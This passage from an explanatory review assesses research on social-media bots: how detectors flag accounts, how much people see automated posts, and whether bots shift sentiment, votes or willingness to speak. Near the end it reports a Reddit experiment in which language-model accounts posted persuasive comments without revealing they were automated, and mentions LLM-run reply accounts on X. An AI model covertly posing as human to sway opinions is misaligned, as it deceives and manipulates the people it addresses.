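With the same Botometer threshold of 0.5, two of the studies flagged about 9% of accounts and a third flagged 22%. The third, from January 2022, excluded repeated tweets and tweets shorter than 80 characters, which probably removed more personal remarks than headlines and so left a larger share of news accounts. It also used later data and possibly a later version of Botometer.

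The threshold of 0.8 in the study by Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez should have flagged fewer accounts. They note that it classed about 14% of accounts as bots, in line with the usual estimate of 9% to 15% for all of Twitter. This comes close to judging a threshold by whether it produces the expected number of bots, which Gallwitz and Kreil warned against. The expected number also came from an earlier version of the same detector. However, the study's table shows only 8.4% of accounts as bots, counting both kinds, and a total of 205,298 accounts, while the text gives 285,000.

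Dates also affect tone. Although Shi and colleagues chose three days, 89% of their tweets come from 11 March 2020, when the WHO declared a pandemic, so their averages mostly describe English-language Twitter on that one day. Zhang and colleagues found that most tweets were neutral by January 2022, and took this as a sign that negative feeling had declined since the crisis began. But Shi's team had used a different program, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Zhang's team also describes its own chart confusingly. It places the negative scores between 0 and 0.5, which is TextBlob's positive range, so readers can't tell from the text whether the remaining tweets were mostly positive or mostly negative.

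The word "positive" may also have affected the scores, since it can describe a test result as well as a sentiment. In Shi's data, it is one of the most typical words in tweets about confirmed cases and deaths, and those tweets scored as positive on balance.

Nearly all of these studies used English tweets, so language explains little of the disagreement among them. Language may help explain why they differ from the Italian COVID-19 data, in which flagged accounts were slightly more positive than others. English keywords bring in tweets about American and British politics, particularly Trump, while the Italian tweets came from a different country's debate and were scored with a different word list.

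Measurements of tone also depend on whether a study includes retweets. Shi and colleagues left them out of their comparison, so their scores reflect only what the accounts wrote themselves. In Ferrara's data, retweets made up 80% of what the high-scoring accounts sent, compared with 62% for the low-scoring ones. A study that includes retweets therefore mostly measures the tone of the human messages that bots retweeted.

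### Optimistic bots in the vaccine debate

Researchers were looking for bots in vaccine debates before the pandemic. The best-known study, *Weaponized Health Communication* (2018), by David Broniatowski and colleagues, examined bots and Russian trolls. According to Shi and colleagues, the Russian accounts gave equal attention to arguments for and against vaccination, a tactic that disrupts discussion. Shi and colleagues wrongly describe the trolls as automated. Another team studied tweets sent after the 2015 measles outbreak at Disneyland in California. According to Zhang and colleagues, it flagged 1.45% of users as likely bots, and these users had sent 4.59% of the tweets.

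The vaccine study by Zhang and colleagues found that flagged accounts supported COVID-19 vaccines, although this history would suggest hostility or at least an even split. The study covers nearly nine months from 11 December 2020, when American regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine. The team divided the busiest months into three stages and found that flagged accounts supported the vaccines in each. When people were asking about side effects, these accounts stressed that the vaccines were effective. During the alarm over blood clots in spring 2021, they pointed out how rare the clots were, and in the summer they wrote that the vaccines worked against the Delta variant.

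The evidence consists of word counts and a few examples. The team read tweets that contained the most frequent words, but it doesn't report how many it read, how many were favourable, or whether the readers knew which kind of account had sent each one. Many of the examples from both groups are news headlines. One flagged tweet, a reply to two other users that celebrates the vaccines as a success for Brexit, reads very much as if a person wrote it to express an opinion.

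Flagged accounts also do not seem to have avoided bad news. They used the phrase "blood clot" 1,726 times in the spring of 2021, or 19% of all its uses by the two groups, although they sent only 11% of the tweets over the whole period. Accounts that pass on headlines would mention the clots often because the clots were in the news. The choice of hashtags probably encouraged this focus on news. The team searched for the names of four vaccine manufacturers, which attract business reporters and investors, and avoided the general tag #vaccine because it also brought in tweets about pets.

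### Passing on anger and becoming angry

Two of the studies compare tone and also examine how emotion spreads. Shi and colleagues took the 62,940 tweets in their data that had been retweeted, identified the retweeters, and checked those accounts with Botometer. For each emotion, they added up the tweets' scores over all 416,204 retweets, so an angry tweet with a score of 5 that three people retweeted would add 15 to the total for anger. They then split each total by who had retweeted whom.

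People retweeting other people accounted for most retweets on every topic, from 73% to 95%. Flagged accounts generally retweeted people's negative messages more than people retweeted theirs. Anger about COVID-19 in the US was an exception, where people retweeting flagged accounts made up 12% of retweets and flagged accounts retweeting people made up 10%. People rarely retweeted flagged accounts' messages expressing sadness about health risks.

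The team calls this "emotion transmission" and writes that bots triggered the spread of anger. But retweeting an angry message doesn't show that the message made anyone angry. People may have been angry already, and might otherwise have retweeted somebody else's tweet. A difference of two percentage points could also come from one or two popular tweets. In their discussion, Shi and colleagues say they have confirmed that bots were "intentionally engaged in manipulating public opinion and sentiments", but in their limitations they write that "we cannot conclude the intention of social bots".

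Elayan and Sykora found that bots retweeted substantially more messages of stress and fear than human accounts did. They suggest that bots may amplify these feelings and so influence the public mood. But retweets repeat what someone else wrote, so they increase the amount of fear expressed on the platform without necessarily making anyone more afraid. Elayan and Sykora also found bot-like behaviour in 48% of highly active accounts, compared with a little over 15% of active users in general. Some of these bot-like accounts may have belonged to very active people, who may also have been among the most worried about the pandemic.

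To detect a change in people's tone, researchers would need to compare what the same people wrote before and after seeing bots' messages, and also what similar people wrote without seeing them. None of the seven studies does this. Ferrara's method could even hide such a change, because it drops any phrase that is among the ten most common in both groups. If large numbers of people had adopted a bot slogan, it would have disappeared from his results.

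## Whether people see automated posts

To find out whether bots change what people write, researchers first need to know who saw the bots' messages. Exposure, meaning how often people see automated posts, can differ enormously from the number of posts, because a dataset may include a thousand tweets that nobody read, and one tweet can reach a million people if a celebrity retweets it. The argument's fourth premise, that people see bots' messages, therefore needs its own evidence.

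### Followers, retweets and views

Outside researchers usually can't see who read a tweet, so they use substitutes such as follower counts. *Automatically Appraising the Credibility of Vaccine-Related Web Pages Shared on Social Media* adds up the followers of every account that tweeted or retweeted a link and describes the total as the maximum possible audience. If an account with 1,000 followers tweets a link ten times, this counts as 10,000 potential exposures, although at most 1,000 followers saw the link. Most of them may have been offline, and some may be bots. The total also omits people who found the tweet through a search, so it isn't strictly a maximum.

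A retweet or reply from a person is better evidence, because that person has probably seen the tweet. But people who read without reacting leave no record. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates what they saw with a formula:

tweets seen this month = a × retweets made last month + b,

where a and b are the values that best fit the data. If a were 50 and b were 100, someone who retweeted four times last month would see 300 tweets this month. Someone who reads for hours every day and never retweets would see only 100.

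The most direct measure of whether people see a tweet is its view count, or number of impressions, which is the number of times Twitter showed it to users. Twitter began giving researchers this count shortly before *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) analysed it, which was too late for the migration and COVID-19 studies. An impression means only that the tweet appeared on a screen, and the user may not have read it. The paper found that a typical tweet gets half its impressions within about 80 minutes, so if a platform removes a bot's tweet the next day, nearly everyone who would have seen it already has.

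### Evidence that bots reach people

*Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) draws on about 3.6 million tweets from 523,000 accounts around Catalonia's independence referendum of 1 October 2017. A detector flagged nearly one user in three as a bot. These accounts sent 23.6% of the posts, and 19% of all interactions were directed from bots to humans. Bots mostly interacted with well-connected people. Only bots linked certain hashtags to the independence cause, including one meaning "they are beasts". The team concluded that bots had increased independence supporters' exposure to inflammatory content.

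However, about three-quarters of the interactions from bots to humans were retweets, which count as directed at whoever wrote the original message. The bot's followers might see the message because of the retweet, but the 19% doesn't include them.

Interactions from humans to bots are more informative, and they were rare. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports that 76% of interactions were between humans, 19% went from bots to humans, 3% from humans to bots and 2% between bots. People therefore directed only about 4% of their interactions at bots, which had sent nearly a quarter of the posts. Bots may have had a larger audience among independence supporters, who interacted with them almost 100 times as often as opponents of independence did in the most closely connected part of the network.

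Stella and colleagues read a sample of 2,413 tweets from bots and people and found that the bots had mainly promoted news headlines from prominent accounts. Police had used violence on the day of the vote, so those headlines were bound to be grim. Many of the bots' followers would have seen them anyway.

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) provides stronger evidence that people see what bots post. The researchers tracked 389,569 articles from 120 unreliable websites during and after the 2016 American election campaign, and collected all 13.6 million tweets that linked to them. In a random sample of 915 of the accounts involved, Botometer flagged 6%, which had sent 31% of the tweets. The 31% figure is based on only about 55 accounts.

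People retweeted articles posted by flagged accounts as often as articles posted by other people. If the flags are right, at least some bots had human readers who passed their links on. Shao's team also found that as flagged accounts tweeted an article more, people's tweets of it rose disproportionately. But a sensational story could attract both groups without either influencing the other.

Shao and colleagues' best-known finding is that, among accounts that shared the 1,000 most viral articles, flagged accounts were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. They conjecture that this early support exposed many users to the articles and helped them spread. Testing that would require a comparison with articles that didn't spread, because bots may have shared those just as quickly. A website that automatically tweets its own headlines would also produce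 a burst of automated activity in the first seconds.

Some bots tried to get the attention of people with large audiences. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about millions of votes by illegal immigrants. The data don't show whether he saw any of them.

The largest view count comes from the campaign group Global Witness, which identified 45 bot-like accounts on X in 2024. The accounts had produced about 610,000 posts and more than four billion impressions since late May (The Star, *Bot-like accounts on X fuel US political conspiracies, watchdog says*, 2024). Some of the posts were about anti-migrant protests in Ireland. If both totals cover the same two months, each account posted about 200 times a day and each post had about 6,600 impressions. The accounts clearly had an audience, but very active people may have been running them.

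### Evidence that their audience is small

*Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) compared the Catalan referendum with the Yellow Vests protests in France in late 2018, using tweets from about 630,000 and 880,000 accounts. It separated bot-like accounts that had Twitter's verified badge, such as news organisations and journalists, from unverified bots. The verified group made up less than 1% of accounts but received far more retweets per account than unverified bots, even after the researchers allowed for follower numbers. Unverified bots received only slightly more retweets than humans did.

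The researchers also checked whether bots had made some news outlets more prominent on Twitter than on the web. Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter had more bots retweeting them, but also more people. The connection disappeared when the researchers measured bots as a share of each outlet's retweeters.

The detector classified about four in ten accounts as unverified bots, a share so high that many of them were probably people. That makes the small difference between bots and humans hard to interpret. The lead of verified accounts over everyone else is more reliable, because Twitter's badge shows which accounts were verified. An account can also be less visible than a national newspaper and still be seen. Together, the unverified bots produced more content and interacted with more people than the verified accounts did.

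*Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout* ranks accounts by how effectively they spread tweets. It reports that the number of bots among the top 100 fell from 15 or 16 to 4 after the rollout began, and attributes the fall to Twitter's new policy against vaccine disinformation. The ranking identifies accounts that were good at getting retweets, but it doesn't measure how many people saw their tweets.

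The most useful study starts with readers instead of bots. In *Limited role of bots in spreading vaccine critical information*, Dunn and colleagues (2020) sampled 53,188 active American Twitter users and checked which accounts they followed. They then counted how many of 21 million vaccine tweets each user could have seen from those accounts between January 2017 and December 2019. The last column gives the range for the middle half of users.

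| Tweets a user could have seen | Median | Middle half of users |
|---|---|---|
| All vaccine tweets | 757 | 168 to 4,435 |
| Critical of vaccines | 27 | 6 to 169 |
| From bots | 0 | 0 to 12 |

At least half of the users could not have seen any vaccine tweets from flagged accounts they followed. At least three quarters could have seen no more than 12 in nearly three years, or about one every three months. Most of the flagged accounts that critics later checked by hand belonged to people, so exposure to actual bots may have been even lower, unless the detector also missed many bots.

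Vaccine-critical tweets mostly reached a small group. For 5.8% of users, most of the vaccine tweets they could have seen were critical. Of these users, 8.8% had retweeted a bot, compared with 2.1% of the whole sample. Dunn warned that counting only what bots post could make that content "seem much more important than it really is", according to The Communication Initiative's *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information Among Active Twitter Users*.

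These figures overstate how many tweets people saw from accounts they follow, because nobody reads everything in their feed. But they leave out tweets people found through searches or recommendations. They also don't measure whether bots helped make the human tweets in a user's feed more popular.

### Reaching readers without followers

A bot can increase the audience for someone else's post without being seen itself. Many of the tweets in a user's feed are there because a program ranked them highly. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) examines the ranking code that the company published in March 2023. For each tweet, the program predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, and then calculates

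score = w₁ × like + w₂ × retweet + w₃ × reply + w₄ × quote,

where each w is a weight that sets how much that reaction counts.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a retweet a weight of 2, and the program predicts a 4% chance that a user will like a minister's tweet and a 1% chance that they will retweet it. Ignoring replies and quotes, the tweet's score is 0.06. If hundreds of bots retweet the minister and the program counts this as interest, the predictions might rise to 6% and 2%, and the score to 0.10. The tweet would then move up in the feeds of people who had never seen the bots. The accounts that repeatedly retweeted Matteo Salvini in the Italian migration debate could have helped him this way, but the Italian data don't show what appeared in people's feeds.

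Research on the ranking program supports parts of this account. In simulations based on tweets about the 2024 American election, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* finds that misinformation gains from the formula because it attracts quick reactions, which can make up for a lack of thoughtful ones. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) finds from impression counts that Twitter significantly amplified unreliable tweets from verified accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares users' ranked feeds with their chronological feeds. It measures an account's amplification as the number of its tweets in the ranked feeds minus the number in the chronological ones, and Elon Musk's was by far the highest. The same measure could show how much the ranking helps bots, or the politicians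 they retweet, but these results don't isolate the effect of bots.

The evidence is much better for Twitter's list of trending topics. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* that operators in Turkey used bots and hijacked accounts to tweet a chosen phrase at the same time, then deleted the tweets within minutes. Twitter's program didn't check whether the tweets still existed, so the phrase entered the list after they had been deleted. The team found more than 19,000 fake trends, which made up at least 47% of Turkey's top five daily trends.

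One of these phrases was a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out", which the wider public took up, causing a controversy. Anyone collecting the tweets the next day would have found many from people but none of the deleted bot tweets. Bots can therefore reach a large audience while adding almost nothing to a later count.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) measured the list's effect on 418 of the Turkish hashtags and 75 that volunteers for India's governing party had promoted by hand. After removing the campaigns' own tweets, they separated users who followed someone already using the hashtag from users who had probably found it in the list. Reaching the list increased the number of new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes, but that was only about one extra tweet a minute. Far more people could have seen the hashtag without tweeting,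 since Twitter showed everyone in a region the same list.

A bot can also reach strangers by replying to a popular post, because people who open the post can see the reply even if the bot has no followers. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users' posts about American elections.

### The data-centre accounts of August 2026

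On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in a single bot farm. According to X's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, about 200 of them had joined the American debate over AI and energy in ways that might mislead the public. Their posts blamed AI data centres for high electricity bills.

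TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no figures for reach or engagement, although the article's own headline says the posts went "to thousands of followers".

Stan (2026), in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, reports that Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who co-wrote the report on AI replies, searched for the accounts in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He used an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots, #capacityauction, and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts".

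That conclusion is probably roughly right for the accounts he found, but a few people may still have read posts that got no likes or replies. According to the summary of Stan's article, most of the bots had no engagement, but 59 is less than a third of 200. A search for one hashtag could also have missed accounts that lasted longer and reached more people. X could show how many people saw the posts by publishing their view counts.

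Larger datasets suggest that failure to reach an audience is common. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections, when it still shared such data with outside researchers. The networks sent 705,864 tweets, and 84% of those received no likes. DiResta warns that accounts in a network often like one another's posts, so even the remaining 16% may not have reached outsiders. But one tweet received 31,303 likes, replies and other reactions, and a few such posts can account for almost all of a network's audience.

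## Whether people respond to automated posts

The migration and COVID-19 studies can't show whether people respond to bots, because nobody can observe what the same people would have written without the bots. Researchers need a substitute for that comparison, and the best evidence comes from elections and from Facebook.

### Why matching tones prove little

Suppose a boat sinks off Lampedusa on a Tuesday night. By Wednesday evening, the share of negative tweets about migration has risen from 40% to 60%, both among bots and among people. The bots' effect on people is

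people's negative share with the bots − people's negative share without the bots.

The bots' effect is the difference between the observed 60% and the percentage the shipwreck alone would have produced. If the shipwreck alone would have produced 55%, the bots added five points, and if it would have produced 60%, they had no effect. The tweets look the same in both cases, so the effect can't be measured from the tweets alone.

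The order of the tweets doesn't show whether people respond to automated posts either. When there is bad news, the tweets from an account that automatically posts headlines will become more negative minutes before most people have heard it, even if nobody reads the account. The tone of a bot that retweets people will instead follow theirs.

The best way to test whether people respond to automated posts is an experiment that randomly decides who sees which posts. Researchers can also look for an outside event that changes what some people see but has no other connection to what they write. If neither is possible, they can follow the same people over time and compare those who saw many of the posts with those who saw few, although the two groups may have differed from the start.

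### Tweets before the Brexit and Trump votes

Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, tried to separate the influence of bots from that of news that bots and people both react to by looking at very short periods. They collected tweets from the months around the 2016 Brexit referendum and the American presidential election, and used hashtags and keywords to find those that supported one side.

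They did not use a trained detector. Instead, they flagged an account on a given day if it met any of four conditions:

- It tweeted unusually often, with a threshold of 10 tweets.
- It sent at least five tweets between midnight and 6 a.m.
- It posted the same text at least three times.
- It had opened shortly before the vote and averaged an unusually high number of tweets a day.

An account counted as a bot if it was flagged on more than half of its days in the data. Bots made up 0.24% of accounts in the Brexit data but sent 12.4% of the tweets. In the American data, they made up 0.2% of accounts and sent 8% of the tweets.

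The team reports that its rules and Botometer gave similar results for 90% of the Brexit accounts. This is weaker evidence for the rules than it seems, because if only 0.24% of the accounts compared were bots by those rules, a rule that called every account human would have agreed with Botometer about as often. The accounts' behaviour during football matches is more convincing evidence. When England and Wales played on 11 June 2016, people's tweets about Brexit fell sharply, while the flagged accounts carried on as before. Some of those accounts could still have belonged to very active people who weren't watching the football.

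To measure influence, the team counted tweets in ten-minute periods and estimated equations of roughly this form:

log(people's tweets h periods later) = a × log(bots' tweets now) + effects of earlier tweets, the hour of the week and the date + error.

Separate terms for each side's bots show whether, for example, people who favoured leaving the EU tweeted more after Leave bots tweeted more. The elasticity, a, is the percentage rise in people's tweets associated with a 1% rise in bots' tweets. If people send 20 tweets for every bot tweet and a is 0.1, one extra bot tweet is associated with two extra human tweets.

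A study of the Brexit debate on Twitter found that each extra tweet from a Leave bot was associated with nearly two extra tweets from human Leave supporters. The figure for Remain was about 0.7. Bot tweets had little association with tweets from people on the opposing side. The extra activity faded within two to four hours.

These results depend on the assumption that, within each ten-minute period, people can react to bots but bots don't react to people. The team's own retweet data suggest that some bots did react to people that quickly. For every ten reasonably popular tweets that people posted about Brexit, other people added about 40 retweets in the first ten minutes and bots added about two. Bots therefore made nearly 5% of these early retweets, although they were only 0.24% of accounts.

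News is a bigger problem, because if a story breaks at 2:03, a bot tweets it at 2:04 and people discuss it at 2:06, the equation counts the discussion as a response to the bot. The team therefore added the number of relevant stories published by major news outlets in each period to the equation, and the results hardly changed. This check is useful, but it gives a minor story the same weight as a prime minister's resignation, and it misses anything people learned from live television or Twitter itself.

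### Did people copy the bots' tone?

Gorodnichenko's team also scored each tweet with TextBlob and repeated the analysis separately for positive, neutral and negative tweets. Positive tweets from bots tended to precede positive tweets from people, and negative tweets preceded negative ones. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether bots shift sentiment, but it is also the result that shared news could most easily explain. A good poll for Leave would prompt positive tweets from both Leave supporters and Leave bots within the same few minutes. The news check counted stories without recording whether they were good or bad, so it can't rule this out.

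The mix of positive, neutral and negative tweets also seems to have changed little, since the daily numbers of all three rose and fell together throughout both campaigns. If bots were provoking people to tweet more, they apparently increased all three kinds of tweet by similar proportions. However, charts of daily totals would not reveal a shift of one or two percentage points.

The team looked for changes of opinion among people who had written at least 20 original tweets. It counted a person as switching sides if they posted for one side, retweeted a bot from the other side, and then posted for that side. About 10% of these users did so at least once in the Brexit data and 6% in the American data. But someone who retweets the other side may already be changing their mind. The team gives no figure for people who switched after retweeting a human, or without retweeting anyone, so we can't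 tell whether bots made switching more likely.

### The vote estimates

The study became famous for its estimates of the bots' effect on votes. The team used its model to calculate what share of people's tweets would have supported each side without the bots, compared this with the actual share on the day before the vote, and converted the difference into votes.

| | Leave | Trump |
|---|---|---|
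| Actual share of people's tweets | 62.76% | 48.09% |
| Estimated share without bots | 60.69% | 54.13% |
| Points of vote share per point of tweet share | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Implied effect of bots on vote share | +1.12 points | −3.62 points |

In these figures the bots helped Clinton, not Trump. An earlier version of the paper put the American effect at 3.23 points, and The National reported that bots might explain that much of the vote for Trump. Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) noticed the error. It also objected to using only the last day's tweets. In the model, bots kept pro-Trump traffic up during the two weeks before the election, and the result favoured Clinton only because her supporters' tweets surged at the end. There is no good reason to think that only the last day's tweets affect votes.

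The conversion into votes is even weaker. The team got the 0.54 and 0.60 by comparing places, and found that regions with more Leave tweets had more Leave votes. That would be expected even if tweets persuaded nobody, because people who favour leaving both tweet and vote that way. For Brexit, even the connection is unclear, since the chart of the 12 British regions gives a slope of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.50. The implied effect on the vote could therefore be anything from about −1 to +3 points. The earlier version used a slope of 0.85, which gave 1.76 points instead of 1.12 for the same difference in tweets.

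Gorodnichenko and colleagues are more careful than much of the coverage of their study. In the published version they moved the vote estimates to an appendix, described the link between tweets and votes as not causal, and wrote of the whole study that "we cannot determine causal effects beyond reasonable doubt". Their results are reasonable evidence that flagged accounts' tweets help to predict what like-minded people will tweet over the next hour or two, but poor evidence that bots moved votes.

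### Voters who saw Russian accounts

A survey can measure opinions directly instead of inferring them from tweets. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a survey that questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and just before the November election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected the tweets of every account these people followed, about 1.2 billion in total, and searched them for messages from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

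People largely ran these accounts, so the study is better evidence about disguised propaganda than about automation. It is still relevant because a bot that passes for an American voter is meant to influence readers in much the same way.

The propaganda reached many people, but very unevenly. About 63% of respondents could have seen at least one Russian post, mostly because someone they followed had retweeted it. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of potential views. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and most of them would presumably have voted for Trump anyway.

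Eady's team then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong dislike of Clinton. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 on eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border and a ban on Muslims travelling to the United States. People with more Russian posts in their feeds didn't move measurably closer to Trump's positions, and didn't come to see the candidates as further apart.

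Because a study can miss an effect if it is too small, the team calculated how large a relationship its data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, it could exclude anything above 0.2 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. For votes, the estimated effect was a loss for Trump of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. The top of that range is about equal to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, though Clinton would also have needed to win other states with larger margins.

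Like Gorodnichenko's, the study can't establish cause, because nobody assigned the Russian posts at random. People whose views were about to change might have followed different accounts. A few strong Republicans received most of the posts, so the result is little evidence of how the same posts would affect undecided voters. The survey also didn't measure the tone of what respondents wrote, so it would miss someone who kept the same opinion of the border wall but tweeted about it more angrily.

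Eady and colleagues raise the possibility that the campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election. Exaggerated reports about bots could likewise lead people to distrust a migration debate if they begin to assume that their opponents are fake.

### Experiments with what people see

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, avoided the problem of shared news by changing what people saw. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of their friends' emotional posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users. The experiment involved 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each had a comparison group that lost a similar number of posts, picked without regard to emotion.

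People adjusted their tone to the posts they saw. Those who saw fewer positive posts used 0.1 percentage points fewer positive words and 0.04 points more negative words in their own posts. Those who saw fewer negative posts used 0.07 points fewer negative words and 0.06 points more positive words. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the news can't explain the differences.

The effects were tiny. A drop of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word in every thousand, or one every 25 posts, since posts in the experiment averaged about 40 words. Hiding positive posts had a larger effect on how much people wrote, which fell by about 3%.

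This experiment is the best evidence that the tone of posts can change the tone of readers' own posts, but it applies only partly to bots. The posts came from friends, whose moods probably matter more to people than a stranger's. The experiment also removed posts, while a bot adds them, and the experiment counted words instead of asking people how they felt. A bot whose tweets appear in a feed once every few months is likely to have much less effect than hiding a large share of friends' cheerful posts for a week.

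Experiments like this are hard to repeat. Facebook hadn't asked users for specific consent, and the journal that published the results later printed *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma wrote that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain to test whether moods spread between Facebook friends. In the 100 largest American cities, a rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative ones by 1.16%. The researchers then checked whether friends in dry cities also became gloomier. Those friends' own weather couldn't explain such a change, and neither could national news, because the comparison allowed for anything that affected every city on a given day.

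Each extra negative post led to 1.29 extra negative posts among the writer's friends, and each extra positive post led to 1.75 positive ones. By this estimate, a rainy day in New York produces about 1,500 additional negative posts there and 700 elsewhere. As a check, the team tested whether the next day's rain affected friends' posts, and it didn't.

These numbers add up the effect on all of a person's friends, which is why they look much larger than those from the Facebook experiment. If someone has 200 friends, 1.29 extra posts amount to one for every 155 friends. Both studies are therefore consistent with the idea that a post barely affects any one reader but can have a noticeable total effect if it reaches many readers, which is difficult for most bots.

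The method could work for bots if a researcher found an event that silenced some of them for reasons unrelated to the debate, such as a technical fault at the company that hosts them. The researcher could then compare people who had been seeing those bots' posts with similar people who hadn't. A mass suspension by the platform would be less suitable, because platforms often suspend accounts at tense moments, when the tone of a debate is changing anyway.

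### Accounts run by language models

In a more recent field experiment, which became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran language-model accounts in a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that they were automated. The researchers recorded whether users marked a comment as having changed their view, so the experiment measured stated opinion, not tone or later behaviour. A draft reported that the accounts earned this mark several times as often as human commenters. The team decided not to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent.

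This is a reason not to assume newer bots will be as ineffective as older ones. But the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, unlike someone scrolling through tweets about a rescue ship, and were ready to read them at length. Users can also concede a point online and still hold their old opinion a week later.

### How a few bots might silence people

Bots could change what people write without changing anyone's opinion. According to the spiral of silence, a theory from the 1970s, people fear being isolated, so they keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. Their silence makes their side look smaller, which leads more of its supporters to keep quiet.

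Björn Ross and colleagues turned this theory into a computer simulation in 2019. Each simulated person holds one of two opinions and has a certain confidence in expressing it. That confidence rises when connected accounts express agreement and falls when they express disagreement, and people speak only while they are confident enough. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2–4% of the accounts could be enough to shift the climate of opinion to their side in two out of three runs.

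For example, a woman who wants rescued migrants to be allowed to land might speak up when she sees eight people who agree with her and eight who don't. If two bots then join the other side, she sees ten against eight and falls silent. A friend who was relying on her support now sees ten against seven and may fall silent too.

The "two out of three" is less dramatic than it sounds. If a network is evenly split, each side should win about half the time without any bots, so the bots improve their side's chances from roughly 50% to 67%. The result also depends on several assumptions:

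- People treat a bot's opinion as seriously as a person's.
- The bots never lose confidence or go quiet.
- The two sides are so closely matched that a small push can decide the outcome.
- People hear enough from outside their own circle for silence to spread.

A bot's influence also depends on its position in the network. In the simulations, the best-connected account determined the winning opinion 60–70% of the time, but real bots are often at the edge of the network, as the flagged accounts were in Sweden's election.

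In *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021) kept the same behaviour but changed the assumption about outside contact by dividing the network into communities. The more communities there were, and the fewer links between them, the less often one opinion disappeared from the whole network, because its supporters could still hear from one another. In the Italian migration debate, most users retweeted only one political camp, so a few anti-immigration bots would have had trouble silencing supporters of the charities.

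Some evidence supports the mechanism itself. Juncosa (2025) found that people rely heavily on their perceptions when deciding whether to express political opinions, and that toxic conversations discourage participation. Cabrera and colleagues also cite work in which what people saw online slightly affected their estimate of public opinion. Neither finding shows that bots have silenced anyone. A test would need to count the people who stopped posting, which is hard to do with a dataset that contains only posted tweets.

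In *The strength of weak bots*, another simulation study, Keijzer and Mäs argue that a bot with little direct influence can spread its view further than one with a lot. A very persuasive bot may pull its contacts so far from their friends' opinions that the friends stop listening to them. A weaker bot moves its contacts only slightly, so their friends keep listening and the change spreads. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that people ignore those whose opinions differ too much from their own.

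### When recent tone predicts the next tweet

Aletti and colleagues measured the tone of the Italian tweets to fit a model of how tone changes over time. The model starts from an urn of coloured balls, where white balls stand for positive tweets and black balls for negative ones. Each new tweet is a ball drawn at random, which goes back into the urn with some extra balls of the same colour, so a run of positive tweets makes another positive tweet more likely.

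In the original version, known as a Pólya urn, every past tweet counts equally for ever, so the mixture gradually settles down. Aletti's team used a version in which older tweets count for less and less. After many tweets, it comes close to two equations:

chance that the next tweet is positive = (1 − g) × baseline + g × recent tone

new recent tone = β × old recent tone + (1 − β) × latest tweet

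The latest tweet counts as 1 if positive and 0 if negative. β controls how slowly earlier tweets lose influence, and g, the feedback weight, controls how closely the next tweet follows recent tone. If the baseline is 50%, recent tone is 60% positive and g is 0.9, the next tweet has a 59% chance of being positive.

The team reports that for migration and COVID-19 its urn model predicted tweets about twice as well as always predicting whichever tone had been more common. Nearly all of that advantage comes from giving probabilities near 50% instead of picking one tone. When tweets are evenly divided, always predicting "positive" gives an average squared error of about 0.5, while predicting a 50% chance every time gives 0.25. The urn model reduced this to about 0.243 for migration and 0.246 for COVID-19, so recent tone helps prediction only a little. For migration, the improvement is about what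 would be expected if the chance of a positive tweet drifted by some eight percentage points around its average.

### What if the feedback were causal?

Aletti's team fitted the model to predict tweets, not to find out what causes them. If recent tone did influence what people write, bots would affect overall sentiment both by adding their own messages to the mix and by prompting people to imitate their tone, who would then be imitated by others.

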